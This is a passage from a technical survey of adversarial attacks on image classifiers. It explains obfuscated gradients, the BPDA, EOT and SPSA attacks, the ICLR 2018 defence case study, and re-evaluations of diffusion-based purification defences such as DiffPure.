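Papernot and colleagues also tried substitute models against two defences. Defensive distillation stopped FGSM when they attacked the distilled network directly, but examples built on a substitute fooled it. The result for adversarial training depended on the size of the changes used in training. A network trained on changes of size 0.15 was attacked with changes of size 0.3. It mislabelled 10.1% of the examples built on the network itself and 38.5% of those built on a substitute. For a network trained on changes of size 0.3, the figures were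 0.9% and 1.3%. Papernot and colleagues concluded that training on very small changes masks gradients, while training on larger ones gives real protection. Later experiments with multi-step attacks showed that one-step training can mask gradients even when the changes are larger.

*Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* (2016) generalised the finding: adversarial examples made on a substitute model can evade a defence that hides gradients without correcting the model's mistakes. This is a good reason to try a transfer attack, though a failed one is only weak evidence that the defence is robust.

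### Obfuscated gradients

A network can learn to mask its gradients, as in the degenerate minimum that Tramèr and colleagues found in FGSM training. Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, studied defences whose design makes masking unavoidable. They called the result obfuscated gradients and described three forms:

- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong, usually because the defence includes a step such as rounding.
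- Stochastic gradients change from one run to the next, because the defence makes random choices.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients become uselessly small or large on their way back through a very long computation.

#### Shattered gradients and BPDA

Many defences pass the image $x$ through a preprocessor $g$ and then classify $g(x)$. If $g$ has no usable gradient, the attacker can use backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA). The attacker:

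1. runs the image through the complete defended model, including the real $g$, and computes the loss;
2. backpropagates through the classifier to get the gradient at $g(x)$;
3. continues back through a smooth function that resembles $g$, instead of through $g$ itself;
4. changes the image in the resulting direction, returns it to the allowed region and repeats.

A preprocessor that cleans an image usually leaves it looking much the same, so $g(x) \approx x$. The simplest smooth substitute is then the identity function, whose slope is 1. Step 3 leaves the gradient unchanged, and

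$$\nabla_x L(g(x)) \approx \nabla_u L(u)\big|_{u=g(x)} .$$

Suppose a model has a single input between 0 and 1, its loss rises with slope 1, and its label flips when the input reaches 0.5. The defence rounds the input to one decimal place before the model receives it. The attacker starts at 0.44 and may change the input by up to 0.03.

The input 0.44 rounds to 0.4, as do the values just above and below it, so the gradient is zero and PGD leaves the input unchanged. With BPDA, the attacker takes the slope of the loss at 0.4, which is 1, and treats the slope of the rounding as 1 too. The product is positive, so the attacker raises the input to 0.47. The real defence rounds this to 0.5, and the label changes.

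The rounding made this input easier to attack. The undefended model would still have labelled 0.47 correctly, but rounding moved the boundary from 0.5 to 0.45. This shift makes inputs below the boundary easier to attack and those above it harder.

The example also shows why the real defence must stay in the forward pass. An attacker who left the rounding out of both passes would see that 0.47 is below 0.5 and conclude that the attack had failed. Athalye and colleagues found that using the smooth function in both passes was useless against one defence and many times less effective against another.

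Because each step is slightly wrong, a BPDA attack often needs more steps, and a poor substitute function can move it in the wrong direction. Dhillon and Carlini (2020), in *Erratum Concerning the Obfuscated Gradients Attack on Stochastic Activation Pruning*, warn that attacks often do worse with BPDA than without it unless the attacker applies it very carefully.

#### Thermometer encoding

In *Thermometer Encoding*, Buckman, Roy and colleagues replaced each pixel value with a row of ones and zeros, like the marks on a thermometer. With ten levels, 0.66 becomes 1111110000. Raising the pixel to 0.69 leaves the code unchanged, but raising it past 0.7 turns the next zero into a one. They wanted to make networks behave less linearly, since Goodfellow and colleagues had blamed adversarial examples on linearity. They reported that the encoding raised the best CIFAR-10 accuracy under the strongest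 known white-box attack from 50.00% to 79.16%.

That figure came from combining the encoding with adversarial training. Ordinary PGD cannot work on the digits, so Buckman and colleagues designed a special attack for them and used it in both training and testing. Examples transferred from an ordinary adversarially trained network lowered accuracy to 67%, further than this white-box attack did, which was already a sign of trouble.

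For BPDA, Athalye's team replaced each digit with a ramp that is zero below the digit's threshold and rises with the pixel value above it. The attack uses only the ramp's slopes, so it doesn't matter that the ramp's values don't match the real digits closely. With the encoding alone, accuracy at a budget of 0.031 (about 8/255) fell from 50% under the special attack to 0% under BPDA. With adversarial training as well, it fell from 80% to 30%.

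The adversarially trained model with the encoding was considerably less robust than a PGD-trained model without it, because adversarial training needs a strong attack to train on and the encoding had left the developers with only a weak one.

#### Shattering by accident

Gradients can disappear because of limited numerical precision. *Busting the Paper Ballot* (2025) describes networks trained to read marks on ballot papers, which were often so confident that their two output probabilities rounded to exactly 1 and 0. The gradients then became zero, as they had with defensive distillation, although nobody had added a defence. Changing the loss function restored usable gradients for the attack.

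A detector based on local intrinsic dimensionality measures the distances from an image to its nearest neighbours inside the network, and uses them to estimate how many dimensions the surrounding data fill. Its developers tried to evade it with an attack that could change the image by any amount, and never succeeded. The formula has a gradient, but it describes the distances to the current neighbours, and the neighbours change as the image changes. Athalye and colleagues avoided this problem by making high-confidence adversarial examples while ignoring the detector. It accepted 97% of them as normal, compared with 98% of unaltered images. The developers had proposed the measure as a way to study adversarial examples, not as a defence.

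#### Stochastic gradients and EOT

If a defence makes random choices, a gradient computed for one set of choices may be wrong for the next. Expectation over transformation (EOT) looks for a change that works on average. For a random transformation $t$, the attacker uses

$$\nabla_x \,\mathbb{E}_t\big[L(t(x))\big] = \mathbb{E}_t\big[\nabla_x L(t(x))\big],$$

which means that the gradient of the average loss is the average of the gradients. Before each step, the attacker draws several transformations, computes the gradient through each one, and averages the results.

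Suppose the slope for one pixel is +3 in 40% of draws and −1 in the other 60%. The average is +0.6, so the attacker should raise the pixel. A single draw gives the wrong sign 60% of the time, so an attack that follows single draws will tend to lower the pixel. The average of ten draws has the right sign about 83% of the time.

Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017), in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, had developed expectation over transformation (EOT) to fool classifiers with physical objects. They averaged over camera angles, lighting and printing errors to design the surface of a 3D-printed turtle. An ImageNet classifier classified the turtle as a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs from different viewpoints, and as a turtle in only two. Random shifts or resizing in a defence are easier to average over than the variations in real photographs, because the attacker knows exactly which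 transformations are possible.

Xie and colleagues proposed such a defence for ImageNet. It resizes each photograph to a random size from 299 to 330 pixels across and pads it at random to 331, which gives about 12,500 possible versions. Their strongest attack used a small, fixed selection of those versions and left accuracy at 32.8%. They called an attack on a much larger selection "computationally impossible". EOT draws new versions at each step, so it doesn't need to try them all. It reduced accuracy to 0.0%, even though Athalye and colleagues counted an attack as successful only if the defended model misclassified the image in all ten of ten trials.

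#### Combining the two methods

*Countering Adversarial Images using Input Transformations* (Guo, Rana and colleagues, 2017) relies on both missing gradients and randomness, and names both as strengths of its defence. One of its transformations discards random pixels and rebuilds the simplest image consistent with the rest. Another, image quilting, replaces every small patch of the image with a similar one from a million patches of clean photographs, so no pixel the attacker changed remains.

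Guo and colleagues' best defence stopped 60% of attacks by an attacker who had the network's parameters but did not know about the defence. Athalye and colleagues attacked random cropping with expectation over transformation (EOT), JPEG compression and rounding with backward pass differentiable approximation (BPDA), and pixel removal and quilting with both. Accuracy fell to 0% at the smallest perturbation budget that Guo and colleagues had considered. Quilting replaces the attacker's pixels with clean patches, but the attacker's changes still influence which patches the defence selects.

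#### Vanishing and exploding gradients

Some defences run a long optimisation on each image before classifying it. PixelDefend and Defense-GAN, for example, search for a natural-looking image close to the input. Backpropagating through such a loop multiplies the gradient by a factor at every step. After 100 steps, a factor of 0.8 shrinks the gradient to about two ten-billionths of its original size, while a factor of 1.2 makes it about 80 million times larger.

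The attacker can skip the loop with BPDA, or avoid it by reparameterisation. This means writing the image as $x = h(z)$, where $h$ is smooth and produces only images that the defence leaves alone:

$$g(h(z)) = h(z).$$

The attacker then searches over $z$ and needs gradients only through $h$ and the classifier. If the defence changes the images $h$ produces at all, the adversarial examples may stop working.

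### The ICLR 2018 case study

Athalye and colleagues tested these methods on papers accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. In their talk about the work, they counted 13 papers on defences, nine of which claimed white-box robustness without a mathematical proof. They attacked all nine under the papers' own threat models.

| Defence | Source of obfuscation | Dataset | Accuracy under attack |
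|---|---|---|---|
| Thermometer encoding | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Local intrinsic dimensionality | Shattered | CIFAR-10 | 5% |
| Guo and colleagues' transformations | Shattered, stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| Stochastic activation pruning | Stochastic | CIFAR-10 | 0% |
| Random resizing and padding | Stochastic | ImageNet | 0% |
| PixelDefend | Vanishing or exploding | CIFAR-10 | 9% |
| Defense-GAN | Vanishing or exploding | MNIST | 55% |
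| PGD training | None | CIFAR-10 | 47% |
| Cascade adversarial training | None | CIFAR-10 | 15% |

Seven of the nine defences relied on obfuscated gradients. Athalye's team counted six of those as completely broken and the seventh, Defense-GAN, as partly broken. If a paper combined its defence with adversarial training, the table gives the result for the defence alone.

The two exceptions train on adversarial examples. The model trained with PGD kept 47% accuracy under attack at a perturbation budget of 0.031, and the attacks did not contradict anything Mądry and colleagues had claimed. They had also run every check for gradient masking that Athalye and colleagues recommend.

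Cascade adversarial training, by Na and colleagues, generates adversarial examples with an iterative attack on one network and adds them to the training data of a second, which also trains on one-step examples. Its claims also held up, but they were modest. Na and colleagues had tested it with the Carlini-Wagner attack and reported 16% accuracy at a perturbation budget of 0.015, while PGD training keeps more than 70% at the same budget.

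#### A mistake in one of the attacks

One of the nine results, for stochastic activation pruning, was wrong, although the conclusion held. This defence randomly switches off some of a network's internal units, mostly those with weak signals, and strengthens the rest to compensate. Its developers had tested it only against attacks that take a single gradient step. Athalye and colleagues averaged ten gradients at each step and reported 0% accuracy.

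Two years later, Guneet Dhillon, who had helped develop the defence, and Nicholas Carlini, who had written the attack code, found that this code used a weakened copy of the defence. The original averages its output over many random runs, but Carlini's copy used a single run. To keep the copy accurate on clean images, he had doubled the number of units it sampled, which made the network less random than its developers intended.

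The 2018 attack produced the chosen wrong label less than half the time against the correct version of the defence, even after 10,000 steps. Examples transferred from the undefended network succeeded 70% of the time, which suggested that the defence was masking its gradients. Dhillon and Carlini therefore kept the random pruning in the forward pass and used the undefended network's gradient in the backward pass. This form of BPDA reduced accuracy to 0.1%.

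They found the error only because both teams had published their code. The error had exaggerated the effect of an attack, whereas most mistakes in this field exaggerate the strength of a defence.

### Adversarial risk and its surrogate

Uesato and colleagues reached similar conclusions in the same month with different methods, and offered a theory of why such defences keep appearing. Ideally, a developer would know a model's worst-case risk, its highest loss on any input it might meet. Finding it would require searching all realistic inputs and knowing the correct label for each. Uesato and colleagues therefore use the adversarial risk $R(\theta)$ instead, which is the average loss when each input is given the worst change within the budget. The original labels can be reused, because a small change shouldn't alter them.

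An evaluation measures the loss $\hat{R}(\theta,f)$ under one particular attack, which is only a surrogate for the adversarial risk. The amount by which it underestimates that risk is the model's obscurity to the attack. A larger test set brings ordinary test error closer to its true value. It also makes the surrogate more precise, but it doesn't reveal the adversarial examples that the attack misses.

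A training algorithm that minimises the surrogate may reduce the adversarial risk or only increase the obscurity. The same can happen when researchers try many designs and publish those with the best scores. If hiding adversarial examples is easier than removing them, most of the designs they publish will only hide them. This selection effect is stronger when the attack is weaker.

On CIFAR-10, for example, PixelDefend had 75% accuracy and PGD training had 47% in the evaluations that Uesato's team reproduced, so PixelDefend looked more robust. Under stronger attacks, PixelDefend fell to about 10%, while PGD training stayed near 47%.

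Uesato and colleagues recommend judging a defence by its likely obscurity before testing it, by asking whether the chosen attack would find adversarial examples if they existed. It probably would not if the model uses rounding, a long optimisation loop or a preprocessor that the attack ignores. They also argue that developers should want transparent models, meaning ones that are easy to attack efficiently. Such models are easier to evaluate before anyone relies on them, and adversarial training is practical only if the attack is fast.

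### Attacking without gradients

To test defences that hide gradients, Uesato's team used SPSA (simultaneous perturbation stochastic approximation), an older optimisation method that needs only the model's outputs. The attacker:

1. draws $n$ random patterns $v_1,\dots,v_n$, each of which assigns +1 or −1 to every pixel value;
2. runs the model on the image with a small multiple of each pattern added, and again with it subtracted;
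3. weights each pattern by the difference in loss and averages the results;
4. uses this average as the gradient for an ordinary step.

As a formula, with $\sigma$ for the size of the test changes, the estimate is

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{L(x+\sigma v_i)-L(x-\sigma v_i)}{2\sigma}\, v_i .$$

In the rounding example, the true gradient at 0.44 is zero. If $\sigma = 0.02$, the attacker tries 0.46 and 0.42, which round to 0.5 and 0.4. The losses differ by 0.1, so the estimated slope is $0.1/0.04 = 2.5$, and the attacker knows to move up. If $\sigma = 0.005$, both test values round to 0.4 and the estimate is zero. SPSA works here because it compares losses at points away from the current input, so $\sigma$ must be large enough for the two test values to round differently.

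Uesato and colleagues used SPSA only where they needed it. The table shows the accuracy they measured for each defence, first under the kind of attack its developers had used and then under a stronger one.

| Defence | Dataset and budget | Earlier attack | Better attack | Method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JPEG compression | ImageNet, 2/255 | 15% | 0% | SPSA |
| PixelDefend | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 75% | 10% | SPSA |
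| Random resizing and padding | ImageNet, 2/255 | 36% | 1% | Averaged gradients |
| High-level guided denoiser | ImageNet, 2/255 | 75% | 0% | PGD |
| PGD training | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 47% | 51% | SPSA |

The PixelDefend result comes from only 100 images, because both the defence and the attack are slow. The other results come from 1,000. Three of these defences also failed in the ICLR case study, under attacks built in a different way, so one team's coding error is unlikely to explain the failures.

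The guided denoiser, which won the 2017 defence competition, uses a neural network to clean each image before classification. Its gradient is available, but its developers had attacked only the classifier behind it. Obscurity is therefore broader than gradient masking, since a model can be obscure even when its gradient is available, if the attack doesn't use it.

SPSA did slightly worse than PGD against the PGD-trained network, and only 0.2% of images had an adversarial example that SPSA found and PGD missed. If the network had learned to give misleading gradients, a method that doesn't use them should have found many more. Uesato and colleagues call this evidence far from conclusive, but it agrees with the case study.

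A gradient-free attack can also be too weak. Against an undefended ImageNet network, SPSA left 29% accuracy with 256 samples per step, 2% with 2,048 and 0% with 8,192. A new defence that kept 29% accuracy against the 256-sample version would therefore have done no better than the undefended network. Another gradient-free method, ZOO, left 10% with 8,192 samples. The main experiments used 8,192 samples for up to 100 steps, which meant running the model more than 800,000 times for the most resistant images.

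### Signs of masked gradients

Attacks on a model should become more successful as the attacker gains knowledge, steps or budget. Athalye and colleagues list five results that suggest masking because they break this rule or something close to it:

- A one-step attack succeeds more often than an iterative one.
- A black-box attack succeeds more often than a white-box one.
- An attack with no limit on its changes still fails on some images, although it could turn a picture of a cat into one of a dog.
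- Random guessing within the budget finds adversarial examples where the gradient attack finds none.
- A much larger budget barely raises the success rate.

These checks can expose a bad evaluation, but an evaluation that passes them all may still be wrong. Athalye and colleagues said that the signs might not cover every case, yet other researchers began to treat them as a sufficient test. *Gradient Obfuscation Checklist Test Gives a False Sense of Security* (Popovic, Paudel and colleagues, 2022) presents a counterexample, a defence that adds random noise inside the network. It showed none of the five signs, although its robustness came mainly from obfuscated gradients. *Measuring the False Sense of Security* (2022) treats masking as a matter of degree and proposes ways to measure it, so that researchers can compare models without designing a new attack for each one.

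Plotting the loss around an image can also reveal the problem. *Evaluating the Robustness of the "Ensemble Everything Everywhere" Defense* (2024) plotted it for a recent randomised defence and found a jagged surface with many local minima. Holding the random choices constant made the surface much smoother, but a significant local minimum remained, so randomness was only part of the cause. The paper concludes that two existing tests, one of which is plotting the loss, would have shown that the original evaluation was unreliable.

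*Keep It Real* (2025) used an even simpler check on defences that compress and reconstruct an image before classifying it. When the researchers replaced the gradient of one such defence with random noise, the attack worked about as well as before. The gradient had given the attacker almost no useful information, so the defence's apparent robustness probably came from gradient masking.

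## Do projections learned by generative models hold up better?

Generative models can learn a curved set of natural images, whereas PCA finds only a flat one. Defences that use these models have kept more of their robustness than PCA or JPEG, but much less than their developers reported. DiffPure, the best-studied example, had a reported accuracy of about 70% on CIFAR-10 at the usual budget of 8/255. Better attacks lowered that to between 43% and 48%, and to 17% or less when the attacker can try repeatedly and needs to succeed only once.

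### MagNet, PixelDefend and Defense-GAN

MagNet, which Dongyu Meng and Hao Chen proposed in 2017, uses autoencoders, networks that compress an image and rebuild it. They are trained only on clean images, so they should rebuild natural images well and unnatural ones badly. MagNet rejects an image if the rebuilt version differs too much from it, and otherwise classifies the rebuilt version. It also chooses at random among several autoencoders and assumes the attacker doesn't know their parameters. Carlini and Wagner got around this by training their own autoencoders and building adversarial examples that fooled them. These examples nearly always fooled MagNet too, and needed only slightly larger changes than they would have without the defence.

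PixelDefend uses a model that predicts each pixel value from the values before it. It goes through the image in order and replaces each value with the most probable one within a permitted distance. If a value is 120 and the permitted distance is 16, the replacement is between 104 and 136. Athalye and colleagues used BPDA to avoid differentiating through this long loop, and their attack reduced accuracy to 9%.

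Defense-GAN relies on a generator $G$, a network that turns a short list of numbers $z$ into an image. For each input $x$, it searches for

$$z^* = \arg\min_z \|G(z) - x\|_2^2$$

and classifies $G(z^*)$. The classifier therefore sees only images that the generator can produce. Athalye and colleagues found that some of these images look like one digit but receive the label of another, so even a perfect projection would not have been enough. The actual search is imperfect and often moved away from those images, which gave the defence some accidental protection. BPDA fooled it on 45% of MNIST digits.

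Nie, Guo and colleagues (2022), in *Diffusion Models for Adversarial Purification*, blamed such failures partly on the generative models of the time. They compared several models as purifiers for a classifier that detects eyeglasses in photographs of faces. Under BPDA with averaged gradients and a budget of 16/255, accuracy was 0% with a variational autoencoder; 10.8% with a generator whose $z$ was found by search, as in Defense-GAN; 75.0% with a generator whose $z$ came from a separate network; and 90.6% with a diffusion model.

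### How DiffPure works

DiffPure, the defence that Nie and colleagues proposed, uses a ready-made diffusion model and an ordinary classifier, and trains neither on adversarial examples. For each input $x_a$, it:

1. adds random noise, which should drown out the attacker's change;
2. uses the diffusion model to remove the noise in many small steps;
3. classifies the result.

The noisy image is

$$x(t^*) = \sqrt{\alpha(t^*)}\,x_a + \sqrt{1-\alpha(t^*)}\,\epsilon, \qquad \alpha(t) = e^{-\int_0^t \beta(s)\,ds},$$

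where $\epsilon$ is Gaussian noise, $\beta$ sets how fast noise enters, and $t^*$, between 0 and 1, sets how much noise to add. To remove it, DiffPure runs time backwards from $t^*$ to 0 and follows

$$d\hat{x} = -\tfrac{1}{2}\beta(t)\big[\hat{x} + 2 s_\theta(\hat{x},t)\big]dt + \sqrt{\beta(t)}\,d\bar{w}.$$

The network $s_\theta$ estimates the score, the direction in which noisy images become more probable. Because $dt$ is negative here, each step moves the image in that direction. The last term adds a little fresh noise, so purifying the same image twice gives different results.

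On CIFAR-10, Nie and colleagues used $t^* = 0.1$. With the usual noise schedule, this multiplies the image by 0.95 and adds noise with a standard deviation of 0.32, on a scale from −1 to 1. A budget of 8/255 is 0.063 on that scale, so the noise's standard deviation is about five times the largest change the attacker can make to a pixel value.

The noise still does not erase the attack, because it is random while the attacker's changes all push in one direction. If the attacker changes all 3,072 values by the full budget, the total shift in that direction is about ten times the noise's standard deviation. A network tuned to that direction could easily detect the shift. DiffPure works only if the denoiser fails to restore the attacker's pattern.

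#### What the theorems guarantee

Nie and colleagues prove that adding noise brings the distribution of adversarial images, $q_t$, closer to that of clean images, $p_t$:

$$\frac{\partial}{\partial t} D_{KL}(p_t \,\|\, q_t) \le 0 .$$

The theorem does not say how close the two are at $t^* = 0.1$. More noise would bring them closer but would also destroy the object in the picture. A second theorem limits how far the purified image can be from the clean one. If the score's length is at most $C_s/2$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

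$$\|\hat{x}(0) - x\| \le \|\epsilon_a\| + \sqrt{e^{2\gamma(t^*)}-1}\;C_\delta + \gamma(t^*)\,C_s .$$

Here $\epsilon_a$ is the attacker's change, $\gamma(t^*)$ is half the integral of $\beta$ up to $t^*$, and $C_\delta$ depends on $\delta$ and the number of pixel values. Every term except the first grows with $t^*$, so the bound is smallest at $t^*=0$, where DiffPure does nothing. For CIFAR-10 at $t^*=0.1$, the middle term alone is about 27 at 95% probability, while the attacker's change has a length of at most 3.5. The bound explains why $t^*$ can't be too large, but it doesn't show that purification brings an attacked image any closer to the original.

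The trade-off appears in the experiments too. Raising $t^*$ from 0.075 to 0.1 lowered accuracy on unaltered images from 91.0% to 89.0% but raised accuracy under BPDA from 77.4% to 81.4%.

### Must the output be a natural image?

Defenders of diffusion purification have a more specific version of the manifold argument. If the score is exact, the probability that an input $x$ comes out as $\hat{x}$ is proportional to

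$$p(\hat{x})\;\exp\!\left(-\frac{\alpha(t^*)\,\|\hat{x}-x\|_2^2}{2\,(1-\alpha(t^*))}\right),$$

where $p$ is the distribution of natural images. The first factor favours natural images and the second favours images close to the input. An image that still contains the attacker's pattern has a very low $p$, so it should almost never come out.

But a natural image can still show the wrong thing. Suppose only two natural images exist, a cat at −1 and a dog at +1, both equally common, and the fraction $\alpha/(2(1-\alpha))$ is 0.5. By this formula, an input at 0.4 comes out as the dog 69% of the time. If an attacker moves the input to −0.1, it comes out as the dog only 45% of the time and as the cat the other 55%, even though every output is still a natural image.

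Kassis, Hengartner and Yu (2024), in *DiffBreak*, attack the other assumption, that the score is exact. The score comes from a neural network, which an attacker can fool like any other. Their attacker purifies the image $N$ times, computes the classifier's probability for the correct label, $M_y$, on each result, and follows the average gradient back through the whole process:

$$x \leftarrow x - \eta\,\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N}\nabla_x M_y\big(\hat{x}(0)_n\big).$$

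Their theorem describes this as an attack on the denoiser. If $\theta_x^t$ stands for the denoiser's behaviour at time $t$ when the input is $x$, the attack in effect solves

$$\max_{\{\theta_x^t\}_{t\le t^*}} \; \mathbb{E}\big[\Pr(\text{wrong label} \mid \hat{x}(0))\big].$$

In the proof, the expected error is an average over all the paths the image can take from noisy to clean. Swapping the gradient and the average shows that the attacker's gradient measures how those paths respond to changes in $x$. The attacker changes the input to push the paths towards images that the classifier mislabels.

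The theorem is weaker than its notation suggests, because the denoiser's parameters never change and the attacker can influence its behaviour only through an image that stays within the budget. The theorem removes the guarantee that outputs are natural, but does not show how far an attacker can steer them. That depends on the particular denoiser and requires experiments to determine.

### DiffPure's accuracy in later evaluations

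*DiffAttack* (2023), one of the first attacks designed for diffusion purifiers, lists three obstacles to computing a gradient through DiffPure: gradients that vanish or explode over many steps, randomness, and memory. Ordinary backpropagation stores the intermediate results of each of the roughly 100 denoising steps. Nie and colleagues avoided storing them by using the adjoint method, which recovers the gradient by solving a second equation and needs very little memory.

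Later evaluations changed how attackers computed the gradient and how many purification runs counted. The main ones are Lee and Kim's *Robust Evaluation of Diffusion-Based Adversarial Purification* (2023); *ADBM* (2024), a paper on a rival purifier; *DiffHammer* (2024), by Wang, Fu and colleagues; and a paper by Kassis and colleagues. All the results below are for CIFAR-10 at 8/255.

| Evaluation | Gradients and attack | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
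|---|---|---|---|
| Nie and colleagues | Adjoint method, AutoAttack | One purification | 70.64% |
| Lee and Kim | Shortened process, PGD | One purification | 46.84% |
| *ADBM* | Full gradients, PGD | One purification | 45.83% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | Selective attack | Average of ten | 42.54% |
| Wang, Fu and colleagues | Selective attack | All ten correct | 22.66% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected full gradients | One purification | 48.05% |
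| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected full gradients | All 20 correct | 30.86% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected full gradients, AutoAttack | All ten correct at every attack step | 17.19% |
| Kassis and colleagues | Corrected full gradients, AutoAttack | Majority of ten | 39.45% |

The evaluations used two sizes of classifier, but the size difference explains little of the decline. Nie and colleagues themselves reported 71.29% for the larger one.

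#### Better gradients

Lee and Kim suspected that the adjoint method gave poor gradients because it depends on the accuracy of a numerical solver. They replaced the denoising process with one that removes the same amount of noise in fewer steps, and backpropagated through that. The gradients were still approximate but much more useful. Under PGD with averaged gradients, DiffPure's accuracy was 74.38% with the adjoint method and 46.84% with the shorter process.

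The choice of attack also mattered. With the same shortened process, AutoAttack left accuracy at 63.60%, almost 17 points higher than PGD did. BPDA, which ignores how the denoiser reacts to the attack, left it at 81.45%. BPDA had defeated PixelDefend, but its approximate gradient worked poorly against diffusion models. Under an L2 budget of 0.5, better gradients hardly changed the result. Lee and Kim measured 79.45% accuracy, while Nie and colleagues had reported 78.58%.

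*ADBM* computed the full gradient using gradient checkpointing, which stores only some intermediate results and recomputes the rest as needed. The result, 45.83%, is very close to Lee and Kim's figure.

Kassis and colleagues found mistakes in earlier checkpointing code, including a rounding error that made the backward pass run the denoiser at slightly different times from the forward pass. With their corrected code, accuracy under attack was 48.05% after only ten attack steps, compared with 62.11% in a recent full-gradient evaluation. The estimates for a single purification therefore agree fairly well, ranging from 43% to 48%.

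Missing gradients had a much larger effect on MimicDiffusion, a purifier that starts from pure noise and uses the input only to guide the denoising. The guidance is itself a gradient, so an attacker needs second derivatives, which standard software doesn't compute by default. The MimicDiffusion paper reported about 92% accuracy under attack, but when Kassis and colleagues included the missing derivatives, the majority label over 128 purifications was correct for 26–28% of images.

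In September 2026, Habibi and colleagues still used the original DiffPure figure, comparing its 71.29% accuracy with 76.63% for their oscillator network. Both figures come from the same version of AutoAttack, so the comparison is consistent. But AutoAttack is a weak test of DiffPure, which would score below 50% under the attacks in the table.

### Why one purification is not enough

Since DiffPure adds fresh noise each time, the same adversarial image can fail on one attempt and succeed on the next. Suppose purification fails on 20% of attempts for every image in a test set. A test that purifies each image once reports 80% accuracy. An attacker who can submit the image ten times succeeds at least once with probability

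$$1 - 0.8^{10} \approx 0.89 .$$

Suppose instead that purification always fails for 20% of the images and never fails for the rest. A single purification per image again gives 80% accuracy, but repeated attempts don't help the attacker. Distinguishing these cases requires several purifications of each image. Wang, Fu and colleagues prove that an unbiased estimate of accuracy over $M$ submissions needs at least $M$ purifications.

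DiffPure is a mixture of the two cases. In Wang, Fu and colleagues' tests, the classifier mislabelled 46.3% of attacked images after some purifications but not others. Even without an attack, it labelled 91.0% of purified images correctly on average, but only 76.6% of images were labelled correctly all ten times. Because the defence's own randomness causes some of the failures, the 22.66% in the table should be compared with 76.6%.

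Repeated attempts matter more in some settings than in others. A login system might block a user after ten failures, but someone trying to get an image past a spam filter can often keep trying.

#### Do the purifications share a weakness?

*DiffHammer* also changes how the attacker averages gradients. Wang, Fu and colleagues argue that some purifications share a weakness while others need different changes to the image, so averaging all their gradients can cancel out useful directions. Their attack estimates which purifications share a weakness and gives those more weight. Average accuracy was 52.7% under ordinary PGD and 42.5% under their attack.

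Kassis and colleagues disagree that selection is necessary. They reran both kinds of attack with their corrected gradients and took a majority vote over ten purifications. DiffPure's accuracy was 38.3% under the selective attack and 39.5% under the non-selective one, a difference of three images in 256. On GDMP, a similar purifier that also uses the input to guide denoising, the selective attack did clearly worse than the non-selective one. Much of the selective attack's original advantage may have come from compensating for faulty gradients.

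Their figure of 17.19% is for the standard attack. Wang, Fu and colleagues had measured 31.05% accuracy with PGD when they required all ten purifications to be correct. With the selective attack, corrected gradients lowered accuracy further, from 22.66% to 10.16%.

These low figures exaggerate the danger somewhat. The attack checks ten purifications at each of up to 100 steps and stops at the first failure, so it gets up to 1,000 chances per image. An image that fails only 1% of the time would almost certainly fail at least once in that many tries. The 30.86% figure avoids this problem because it comes from 20 purifications of the finished adversarial image.

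### Majority voting

Kassis and colleagues propose purifying each image several times and using the most common label. If each purified copy is independently misclassified 20% of the time, the majority of 11 is wrong about 1% of the time. If each is misclassified 60% of the time, the majority is wrong about 75% of the time. Voting therefore reduces errors on images that are usually classified correctly after purification, but increases them on images that are usually misclassified.

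With a vote over ten purifications, DiffPure kept 39.45% accuracy under the full-gradient attack and 72.27% under BPDA. This gap is good evidence that the stronger attack doesn't rely only on an occasional unlucky purification, since one failure in ten is not enough to change the vote. On ImageNet, at a budget of 4/255, Nie and colleagues had reported 44.39% accuracy for DiffPure with one classifier, compared with 39.25% for an adversarially trained network of the same design. Under Kassis and colleagues' attack, DiffPure's accuracy with voting was 29.69%, lower than the adversarially trained network's reported figure.

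Combining adversarial training with input projection did not help much either. Nie and colleagues had found that DiffPure made adversarially trained classifiers more robust. Wang, Fu and colleagues tested one such classifier, which scored 60.0% on its own. When DiffPure processed the images first, the classifier's average accuracy fell to about 52% under the strongest attack, and it classified only about 35% of images correctly all ten times.

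### The low-frequency attack

Majority voting fails against another attack by Kassis and colleagues, but that attack uses a different threat model. They adapted a watermark-removal method that uses a separate filter for each pixel to replace it with a weighted average of its neighbours. The attack learns the filters along with direct changes to the pixels. It produces smooth changes across many neighbouring pixels, which random noise does not easily hide.

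The attack limits a perceptual distance called LPIPS rather than the L-infinity or L2 distance. LPIPS compares two images by the responses they produce inside a trained network. With a limit of 0.05, at which earlier work had found changes hard to notice, the attack left DiffPure with about 3% accuracy on CIFAR-10, even with 128 votes per image. On ImageNet, accuracy was 0% for all three classifiers tested.

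Some of these images may lie far outside the 8/255 limit, so the fall from 39.45% to 3% doesn't show that the attack is stronger on the same problem. It also doesn't show that adversarial training is better, because when Kassis and colleagues put an adversarially trained classifier behind DiffPure, its accuracy under the low-frequency attack was 0.78%.

The result weakens one of the main arguments for purification, that it should work against attacks its developers never considered. Nie and colleagues had supported this claim by testing three kinds of attack. DiffPure scored 70.0% against L-infinity attacks, 70.9% against L2 attacks and 55.0% when the attacker shifted pixels' positions. A network trained on L-infinity attacks scored 49.0%, 19.2% and 4.8%. The advantage on unfamiliar attacks may be partly real, but DiffPure's scores were measured with the same adjoint gradients that had inflated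 its main result.

### Can other purifiers do better?

Wesego and Rooshenas (2026), in *TARO*, replace the single denoising run with an optimisation. At each step, their defence adds a lot of noise to the current image and denoises it, which gives a coarse version $u_c$ with little of the attack left. It does the same with less noise to get a finer version $u_f$, then moves the image towards

$$u_c + \gamma\,(u_f - u_c).$$

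If a pixel is 100 in the coarse version and 110 in the fine one, $\gamma = 1.5$ gives a target of 115. The coarse version supplies the overall shape, and the second term puts back the details that heavy denoising removes.

On CIFAR-10 at 8/255, the best version kept 88.57% accuracy under a PGD attack that used a single step to approximate the gradient through the optimisation. When Wesego and Rooshenas ran AutoAttack through the full process on 128 images, a version that had scored 88.27% under PGD kept 71.09%. Adding a learned model of adversarial changes raised this to 87.50%. In a 64-image test of the low-frequency attack, the version with this addition scored 90.10%, while a DiffPure variant scored 0%.

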